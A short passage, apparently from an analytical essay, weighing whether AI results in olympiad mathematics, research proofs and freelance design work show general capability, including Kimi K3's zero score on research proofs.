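| Biology and materials science had no jump like the one in mathematics | Checkable tasks |

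The second observation fits Litt's forecast in January that models able to do six months of software engineering would probably also do good mathematics. By August, the Bun rewrite and OpenAI's first ten solutions to long-standing problems had both appeared.

Kimi K3's zero on research proofs is the hardest result to reconcile with the view that expert results show general capability, because olympiad problems and research proofs are both mathematics. If a gold-level olympiad score does not guarantee even one correct research proof, it can hardly guarantee competence at accounting. Other models did well on both, however, so the failure may be due more to Kimi K3's training than to a limit shared by all models.

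The rise in freelance scores is the hardest result for the sceptics to explain, because no program can grade most of those projects both reliably and at low cost. It is better evidence of general capability than another theorem would be. However, developers that buy thousands of training environments may have bought some for design and video. If so, the rise shows that they can extend AI to new kinds of work when they pay for training on it.
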